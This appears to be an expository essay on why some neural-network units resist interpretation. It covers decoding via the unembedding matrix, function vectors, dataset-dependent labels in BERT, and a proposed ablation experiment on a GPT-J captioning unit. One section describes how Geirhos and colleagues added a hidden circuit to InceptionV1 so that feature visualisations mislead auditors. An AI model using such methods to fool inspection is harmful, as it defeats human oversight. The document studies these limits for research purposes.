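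One of these neurons, unit 417 in the last layer, moves predictions closer to the overall token frequencies, even though its output vector promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that Pythia tends to predict common tokens more often than their frequency justifies, and that the unit corrects for this.

An invented example shows what such a unit would look like when decoded. Suppose that per million tokens "the" occurs 50,000 times, "horse" 50 times and "lihood" 0.05 times. Each is a thousand times as common as the next, so their log frequencies, minus the average, are about 6.9, 0 and −6.9. A unit that subtracts a tenth of this pattern has the following effect:

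| Token | Change in logit | Effect on its odds against "horse" |
|---|---|---|
| lihood | +0.69 | doubled |
| horse | 0 | unchanged |
| the | −0.69 | halved |

Decoding would rank "lihood" first, followed by the other rarest fragments in the vocabulary, and would put the tokens that matter at the bottom. Doubling the odds of a token that almost never occurs makes no visible difference, while halving the odds of "the" could change the next word.

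Gurnee and colleagues found the same problem in units that make words less likely. They compared the output vector of every unit in GPT-2 Medium with the unembedding rows of all tokens and looked at the shape of the resulting distribution. Some units, called prediction neurons, raise the scores of a small set of tokens far above the rest, such as the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly used as years. Decoding works well for these units. Suppression neurons instead lower the scores of a small set, such as tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. Partition neurons divide the vocabulary into two large groups and raise the scores of one while lowering those of the other. For example, one raises the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the scores of those that don't.

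Skewness, a measure of whether a distribution's long tail is on the high or low side, distinguishes prediction neurons from suppression neurons. Both have high kurtosis, a measure of how extreme the tails are. Partition neurons stand out for their high variance because they move most tokens by a noticeable amount.

| Type of unit | Decoding scores over the whole vocabulary | What the top ten would contain |
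|---|---|---|
| Prediction | a few far above the rest | the words it promotes |
| Suppression | a few far below the rest | tokens it hardly affects |
| Partition | one large group up, another down | a few members of the raised group |
| Token-frequency | rise or fall with log frequency | very common or very rare tokens |
| Entropy | all close to zero | accidental tokens |

The images or texts that activate a suppression neuron could add to the confusion. Gurnee and colleagues found that units that suppress years are active far more often when the next token is a year. They suggest that these units respond when a year is plausible but not certain, and correct for overconfidence. A researcher looking at the texts that most activate such a unit would call it a year unit, but its top ten tokens would have nothing to do with years.

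The partition neuron could pass the readability test without having a theme, because its top tokens all begin with a space, and such tokens are often whole words in GPT-2's vocabulary. A token-frequency neuron that promotes rare fragments would fail. The published lists for GPT-J's unreadable units contain only the top five tokens, so readers can't check whether the bottom of any list is clearer.

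### Units that turn attention heads down

A unit can also control how much an attention head passes on, by shifting the head's attention to the sink at the start of the text. The vector a head collects there is usually very short. Gurnee and colleagues found that for the median head in GPT-2 Medium, it was about 19 times shorter than the average for other tokens. A head that attends mostly to the sink therefore adds little to the residual stream.

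Suppose an attention head gives half its attention to the start of the text and half to other words. If a unit raises the share for the start to 90 per cent, only 10 per cent is left for the other words. The head then passes on a fifth as much from them as before, so its output shrinks regardless of what those words are about.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for such units by calculating how strongly each unit's output vector would raise a head's attention to the start-of-text token. They tested the strongest candidate in layer 4 for one head in layer 5. When they removed the unit's contribution from only that head's input, the head paid less attention to the start-of-text token and its output vector became longer. They show five more units that turn heads down or up in this way.

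This mechanism depends on how the unit's output vector combines with the matrices that determine the head's attention, not on the unembedding matrix. A unit could therefore perform this function well whatever ten tokens it decodes to. It would still have a total effect on the output, so ablation and attribution could both detect it.

### Vectors that steer a model but decode to nonsense

Some vectors in earlier layers change a model's behaviour in a specific way, although the tokens decoded from them look meaningless. One kind is the function vector, a direction in the residual stream that represents a task. Nadaf (2026) extracted function vectors in *Steerable but Not Decodable* by averaging a model's activations over 15 prompts that contained worked examples of a task, such as countries paired with their capitals, and subtracting the average over 15 prompts without examples. Adding the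 resulting vector to the residual stream for a new prompt often makes the model do the task without examples.

Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Even for tasks where the vectors led to the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, such as forming the past tense, they decoded to tokens like "deo", "aber", "aday" and "oman". On average, at most 3.5 per cent of a vector's top 50 tokens were correct answers for the task. This makes sense if the vector represents an instruction such as "give the past tense". The correct answer depends on the verb in the prompt, so a vector that works for every verb need not promote any particular answer.

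These vectors mostly worked best when added at early layers, which leaves many later layers to carry out the instruction. One version of Llama named capitals correctly 88 per cent of the time with a vector added at layer 4 of 32.

A second claim in the study is weaker. Nadaf also applied the logit lens to the models' activations without the added vector, and checked whether the correct answer was among the top ten tokens at any layer. In 10 of the 72 task-model combinations, the vector could steer the model but the lens found the answer less than 10 per cent of the time. Both methods worked in 58, and only the lens worked in three. Those three contradict the study's statement that steering was at least as accurate as the lens for every task on every model.

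The way Nadaf scored the answers may explain some of the ten cases. In the Llama model that named 88 per cent of the capitals correctly, the lens found the capital at most 7.8 per cent of the time at any layer, even after steering. At the last layer, the lens should show the model's own next-token prediction, so it would have found the capital there if the capital had been the next token. Nadaf counted a steered answer as correct if the capital appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, so the model may often have written another word first. Nadaf may also have checked the lens for a different version of the token, such as one without a leading space.

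Nadaf corrected for differences between layers with a simple version of the tuned lens that can only rescale and shift each dimension separately. This recovered only one of 14 cases. Nadaf doesn't explain why there are 14 cases here and 10 elsewhere. A small nonlinear network, trained to predict the answers from the activations, recovered five of the 10. In the other five, the answer may be absent from the activations, or the network may have been too weak to find it.

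This scoring problem doesn't affect the nonsense tokens from the vectors themselves, and Nadaf notes that Todd and colleagues had already seen similar results for six tasks. A vector with a precise and useful effect can therefore decode to a meaningless list of tokens. However, a function vector is a direction that many parts of the network may contribute to, so the result doesn't establish that single units carry instructions.

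### How well do these roles fit the captioning units?

Entropy and token-frequency neurons are a poor match for GPT-J's unreadable units. Stolfo and colleagues studied only final layers, where no later layer can act on a neuron's output, whereas most of the high-scoring captioning units are in layers 5 to 10 of 28. Later layers could respond to a direction that the unembedding matrix ignores, so a layer 9 unit that writes to that matrix's null space could still change more than the model's confidence.

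A unit's position in the input also matters. An entropy neuron changes the length of the vector that produces the next word, but a unit at an image patch can't do this directly because it adds to a different vector. It could have a similar local effect, since GPT-J also normalises the patch's vector before each later attention block. If the unit lengthened that vector from 100 to 125 by adding a direction that doesn't affect the attention heads, the heads would receive only 80 per cent as much of the patch's other content. This could make "horse" more likely if the patch showed something else, but nobody has looked for such units.

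Units that control attention heads match better on depth, because the tested example is in layer 4 of 24. At an image patch, such a unit would change the information that reaches the patch from earlier patches. But the captioning system's input begins with an image patch instead of a start-of-text token, so it isn't clear where the spare attention would go. Function vectors also work in early layers, and an instruction such as "name the main object" would be useful for nearly every photograph.

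Results for text models also suggest that unreadable lists may be normal at this depth. In GPT-2 Medium, Gurnee and colleagues found that prediction neurons become increasingly common only after about the middle of the network, and that suppression neurons outnumber them near the end. The pattern was largely the same in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Layers 5 to 10 of GPT-J come before the middle. If most units there don't promote a clear set of words even when the model processes text, it is less surprising that half of the high-scoring ones fail the readability test in the captioning system.

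A few unreadable units, especially L9.u15864, score highly for photographs of very different subjects, which is the strongest hint that they have a general role. If L9.u15864 has such a role, its list of code markers and web boilerplate would be a side effect of its output vector, not a clue to its function. But a unit that contributes the same amount to every caption might not regulate anything and could just be adding a constant that the later layers depend on.

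Two kinds of ablation could distinguish these possibilities. If the unit acts as a constant, replacing its activation with its average would have little effect, while setting it to zero could still impair the output. If the unit regulates something that differs between photographs, using the average should also affect the output. One could then repeat the ablation while holding the later attention weights or the normalisation divisors at their original values. If fixing the attention weights removed the effect, the unit would work by redirecting attention, and its decoded tokens would be irrelevant.

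## What should be done with units that cannot be read?

The simplest way to deal with unreadable units is to leave them out, as Schwettmann and colleagues did in some of their experiments. Whether this is harmful depends on the claim the results are meant to support.

### What a filter does to a conclusion

Filtering suits the main aim of the captioning study, which was to show that some units in GPT-J turn images into related words. A few clear examples can establish this, whatever the other units do. The readability test also doesn't use the photographs, so it can't select units because their words match the images.

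Claims about how GPT-J writes captions in general are harder to support, because the filter, which keeps only readable units, can remove most of the evidence. Entries without a recognisable theme account for about 70 per cent of the combined score of the top 20 for the tennis photograph in the supplement, but only 13 per cent for the photograph of cars.

The problem is worst for negative claims. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a captioning system uses a person's sex to choose between "doctor" and "nurse". The auditor looks through the readable units with high scores for "nurse" and finds none that promote words such as "woman" or "her". If five units promoted such words and each had an independent 50 per cent chance of passing the readability test, all five would fail only about 3 per cent of the time, so the negative result would be fairly reliable.

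But units for the same concept may all fail a readability test for the same reason. In MiniGPT-4, several bicycle units would fail because they decode to pieces such as "bi" and "cy". If a concept is spread over a hundred units, perhaps none of them would pass. An audit of readable units can therefore show that a concept plays a part in a decision, but not that it plays none. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that a partial understanding of a model can lead to safety guarantees that later fail.

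The auditor could instead edit the photograph to show a man in place of a woman, then compare the probabilities of "nurse" for the two versions. This doesn't identify the units responsible, but it can be done without reading them.

Researchers who filter out unreadable units can reduce the problems this causes by reporting their main results with and without the filter, as Schwettmann and colleagues did for ablation. They could also report what share of the total attribution score the remaining units account for.

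### Labels that change with the dataset

Removing unreadable units does not correct labels that are clear but wrong. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found such labels in BERT, a language model that turns sentences into vectors. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that activated a given unit most strongly.

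Among questions from the website Quora, unit 221 was most active on those about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it was most active on those that began with a date and described historical events. In novels, it was most active on sentences about people taking things, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie, out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have given the unit a clear label, but the label would have depended on the collection.

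To find out how common this is, two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences. Some sets came from units, some from random directions in BERT's vector space, and some were random sentences:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Most active for a unit | 25 | 80% |
| Furthest along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random choice | 29 | 14% |

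The units had 2.5 different patterns on average across the four collections. The 25 sets in the table cover all four collections, so this average probably comes from far fewer than 25 different units.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the result to how BERT arranges sentences. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the vector space, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to resemble each other. If these are questions about songs in one collection and dated events in another, researchers would give the direction two clear labels, though neither may describe what it encodes.

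The "units" here are the 768 dimensions of BERT's final vector, not hidden units of an MLP block, so it is less surprising that they did no better than random directions.

Some directions in BERT do have a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five bands by how strongly they activated a unit, then checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from band to band. For about 1.6 per cent of unit-word pairs, the trend was the same in all four collections of sentences. This would happen by chance in about one in a hundred million pairs. The method uses sentences from the whole range of activations, while a list of the ten sentences that activate a unit most leaves out nearly all of them.

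*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that some units are less prone to this illusion. It studies units that each predict one particular next token and should behave alike in different contexts, and it draws its examples from several kinds of text. It acknowledges that the illusion could return if a unit's highest activations all came from one kind of text.

GPT-J's token lists don't depend on the dataset, because decoding uses only the network's weights. The match between a unit's words and its images can still change from one dataset to another. The water unit, L12.u9058, is most active on water in everyday photographs, but it might respond to something different in drawings or medical scans.

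### Synthetic images can mislead

Part of the evidence for InceptionV1's cat-and-car unit came from feature visualisation, which produces synthetic images. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that such images can be unrelated to how a unit responds to photographs.

They did this by adding a small circuit to InceptionV1. Let F be the activation of a unit that responds to feathers and D that of a unit that responds to doughnuts. Another unit, E, is a trained classifier that gives 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. In simplified form, a new unit A combines them as follows, where k is a large constant:

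$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(F - k(1-E)\big)$$

With k = 100, a photograph with F = 8 and D = 2 gives A = 0 + 8, so the unit responds to feathers. A synthetic image with F = 1 and D = 9 gives A = 9 + 0. A method that adjusts pixels to increase A therefore produces a doughnut, although the unit does not respond to doughnuts in photographs.

The classifier was right 99.49 per cent of the time. When Geirhos and colleagues used the circuit to change the visualisations of all units in the last layer, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. With a different method, they gave all 512 units of a ResNet-50 layer nearly the same visualisation, with no loss of accuracy.

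Only someone who can alter the network can do this, so it matters mainly when an outside auditor receives a network from a company with something to hide. But Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary InceptionV1. They generated an image for each class, such as "cat", and compared the activations it caused in earlier layers with those caused by photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthetic images scored close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers, so the network processes a synthetic cat differently from a real one in most of its layers, although both activate the cat unit.

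Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing where a function has its maximum and minimum is generally not enough to predict its other values. For most types of function they considered, it doesn't even guarantee a correct guess about whether a new value is closer to the maximum or the minimum. This result covers the worst case, and trained networks may be more predictable. They recommend using feature visualisations to form hypotheses but not to confirm them.

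### Are larger vision models easier to read?

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) found that making networks larger did not by itself make their units easier to read, although one might expect a network with more units to store fewer features in each. The study compared nine image networks with between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, some trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images.

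After seeing example images, participants chose which of two new images would activate a unit more strongly. About 30 people judged each of 767 units, and 76,000 responses passed the quality checks. Colin and colleagues later used a similar task to compare units with directions.

Participants were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network, or about 60 per cent after correcting for lucky guesses. Units were no clearer in larger networks or in networks trained on more images. Participants scored slightly lower on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), the oldest of the nine networks.

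The two new images in this task were the ones in ImageNet that activated the unit most and least. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder by choosing less extreme images, such as those at the 99th percentile of activation instead of the maximum. Accuracy fell sharply, and it fell almost to chance when the examples were synthetic images. The units that were clearest in the easy version did not reliably stay clear in the harder ones.

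Zimmermann and colleagues found no separate peaks in the activations to suggest that units behave differently at high and moderate levels, which would have made the harder task unfair. More likely, participants had learned what the most strongly activating images had in common without understanding the unit's behaviour as a whole.

These networks are image encoders and classifiers, all much smaller than GPT-J, so we can't use the results to predict how many units would be unreadable in a larger captioning system. The results do suggest that designers shouldn't count on scale alone to make units readable. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that designers would have to aim explicitly for readable units. Human tests are too expensive for this, at about 25,000 dollars for the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet, so they published their data to help others develop automatic measures.

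### Describing a unit by what activates it

If a unit's tokens make no sense, one can describe its inputs instead. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, automated this for LLaVA-1.5, whose 7-billion-parameter version has 352,256 units. They recorded each unit's activations on 23,000 image-text pairs and sorted the units by whether they responded to visual tokens, text tokens or both.

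To describe a unit, the researchers gave the language model GPT-4o five of the unit's 20 most activating examples, with the active image patches and text tokens marked. GPT-4o summarised in one sentence what the unit responds to. The researchers then tested this description on five other examples from the same 20. For images, the program Grounded SAM 2 marked the region that fitted the description, such as all patches showing a lamp. For text, GPT-4o predicted the activations. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, where 1 means a perfect linear relation and 0 means none.

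As a comparison, they also had GPT-4o write descriptions from five randomly chosen examples:

| Units respond to | Description from top examples | Description from random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.160 | 0.140 |
| Text | 0.240 | 0.149 |
| Both | 0.235 | 0.175 |

The scores are low, since a correlation of 0.160 means the predictions account for less than 3 per cent of the variation in activation. Using the top examples also helped very little for image units. Perhaps any description of the main object in a picture scores above zero, because many units are more active on objects than on background.

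Scores are low partly because the predicted activations for images can only be 0 or 1. Suppose an object fills 10 of 100 patches, and a unit is equally active on five of those 10 and inactive elsewhere. A perfect description of the object would then score only 0.69. But this limit can't by itself explain an average as low as 0.160. Some descriptions do work well. The description of one unit as responding to trains scored 0.74 and 0.67 on two images.

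The averages also come from a favourable selection. Xu and colleagues scored 800 units of each of the three types, chosen from those that clearly belonged to it. Only about a quarter of all units clearly belong to one type at a cut-off of 80 per cent probability.

Xu and colleagues did not score a fourth group, called unknown units, which respond only weakly to both images and text. They suggest that these units may be redundant, but removing 14.6 per cent of all units, starting with the most clearly unknown, lowered accuracy on 1,000 questions about images from 65.6 to 58.9 per cent. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units lowered it to 54.3 per cent. The unknown units therefore matter less than average, but as a group they still affect accuracy. They differ from GPT-J's unreadable units, which may be strongly active.

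This method could show when an unreadable unit in GPT-J is active, even if the unembedding matrix can't decode the unit's output. It would work best for units that respond to objects. A unit that is active on plain background or at the edge of every image could get a poor score simply because Grounded SAM 2 detects things that a phrase can name.

### A sequence of tests

Several methods together can narrow down why a unit is unreadable, though no single one can explain it. Ablation comes first, because a unit whose removal doesn't change the output may need no further explanation.

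| Test | Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the unit alone | hardly any change | the score is wrong, or other units compensate |
| Check recurrence across images | active for a few subjects | the unit carries information about those subjects |
| | active on almost every image | a general function or a constant |
| Read the lowest tokens | a clear theme | the unit suppresses words |
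| Measure the null-space share | far above that of random vectors | an effect that doesn't work through particular words |
| Compare with contextual vectors | clear words, unlike for random vectors | the original decoding misread the unit |
| Cluster the activating images | several unrelated groups | polysemanticity |
| Decode and ablate units in groups | a clear word, and damage to one subject only | meaning spread over many units |

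The null-space share is the part of a unit's output vector that the unembedding matrix almost ignores. If n₁ to n_r are perpendicular directions of length 1 that the matrix hardly stretches, the share for unit k is:

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{r}(n_i\cdot w_k)^2}{\lVert w_k\rVert^2}$$

For a random vector in GPT-J, this fraction averages r/4096, or about 1.6 per cent for the 64 least-stretched directions. A unit with 50 per cent would stand out.

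A unit can be unreadable for more than one reason. It might respond to two unrelated kinds of image and also write in a direction that the unembedding matrix can't decode. Clustering would reveal the two groups of images, and contextual vectors might reveal the words for both.

### A proposed experiment on L9.u15864

L9.u15864, the unit that recurs in five of the seven photographs, would be a good test case. None of the studies described here has carried out the experiment proposed below. It should include the water unit as a check, since tests that can't identify a readable unit would be of little use. It should also include layer 9 units that are about as active as L9.u15864 but have low attribution scores. Barez and colleagues note recent calls for interpretability claims that others can refute or reproduce, so whoever runs the experiment should publish their predictions first.

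To test the unit by ablation, one would set it to zero, and separately to its average, for 1,000 new photographs and measure the change in the logit of each caption's first noun. The effect may be tiny. In the tennis photograph, the unit's two listed scores add up to 0.006. Its score at each of the other 194 patches was at most about 0.0024, the lowest score in the top 20, so the total can't be much above 0.47. The calculations would need 32-bit precision, because neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are about 0.016 apart in the common 16-bit format, and rounding could hide a change of 0.006 in a logit of that size.

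The unit's score in all 1,000 photographs would be more informative than how often it appears in the top 20, because the score needed to enter the top 20 varies between photographs. One should also measure the unit's activation on a plain grey image. If it is about as active there as on photographs of tennis, houses and rivers, its activation carries little information about what a photograph shows.

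A full ranking of tokens for the unit's output vector would show whether the unit suppresses a recognisable group of words. A high null-space share would be only a hint, since later layers could still use that part of the output. The stored phrases used in the comparison with contextual vectors should come from ordinary text as well as image captions, because captions alone would favour words about pictures.

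The image patches used to interpret a unit should cover its whole range of activations and come from at least two image collections, such as photographs and drawings, to guard against labels that fit only the strongest examples or a single dataset. If one group of patches stood out, such as plain background near the edge, researchers could describe it and test how well the description predicts the unit's activation on new images. Several unrelated groups would support polysemanticity, provided that random directions in the same layer didn't produce equally clear groups.

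L9.u15864 could be ablated together with the three other recurring unreadable units, L10.u4819, L10.u927 and L9.u3561. There are only 15 combinations of one or more of these units, so one could test them all. Suppose that removing each unit alone lowers the noun's logit by 0.02, but removing all four lowers it by 0.3. The joint effect would exceed the sum of the separate effects by 0.22, which would suggest that the units compensate for each other. Ablating larger groups, chosen by subject and without using the noun's logit, would then show whether L9.u15864 helps to carry a concept such as "tennis".

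The small-group ablations would take 17 runs per photograph, or 17,000 in total. Each photograph would need one unaltered run, 15 runs with different combinations of units set to zero, and one run with L9.u15864 set to its average.

If L9.u15864 were equally active on the grey image and replacing its activation with the average changed nothing, leaving it out of a study of image content would have done no harm. If its activation instead varied with some property of the image and affected the caption, the readability filter would have removed a unit that carries visual information.
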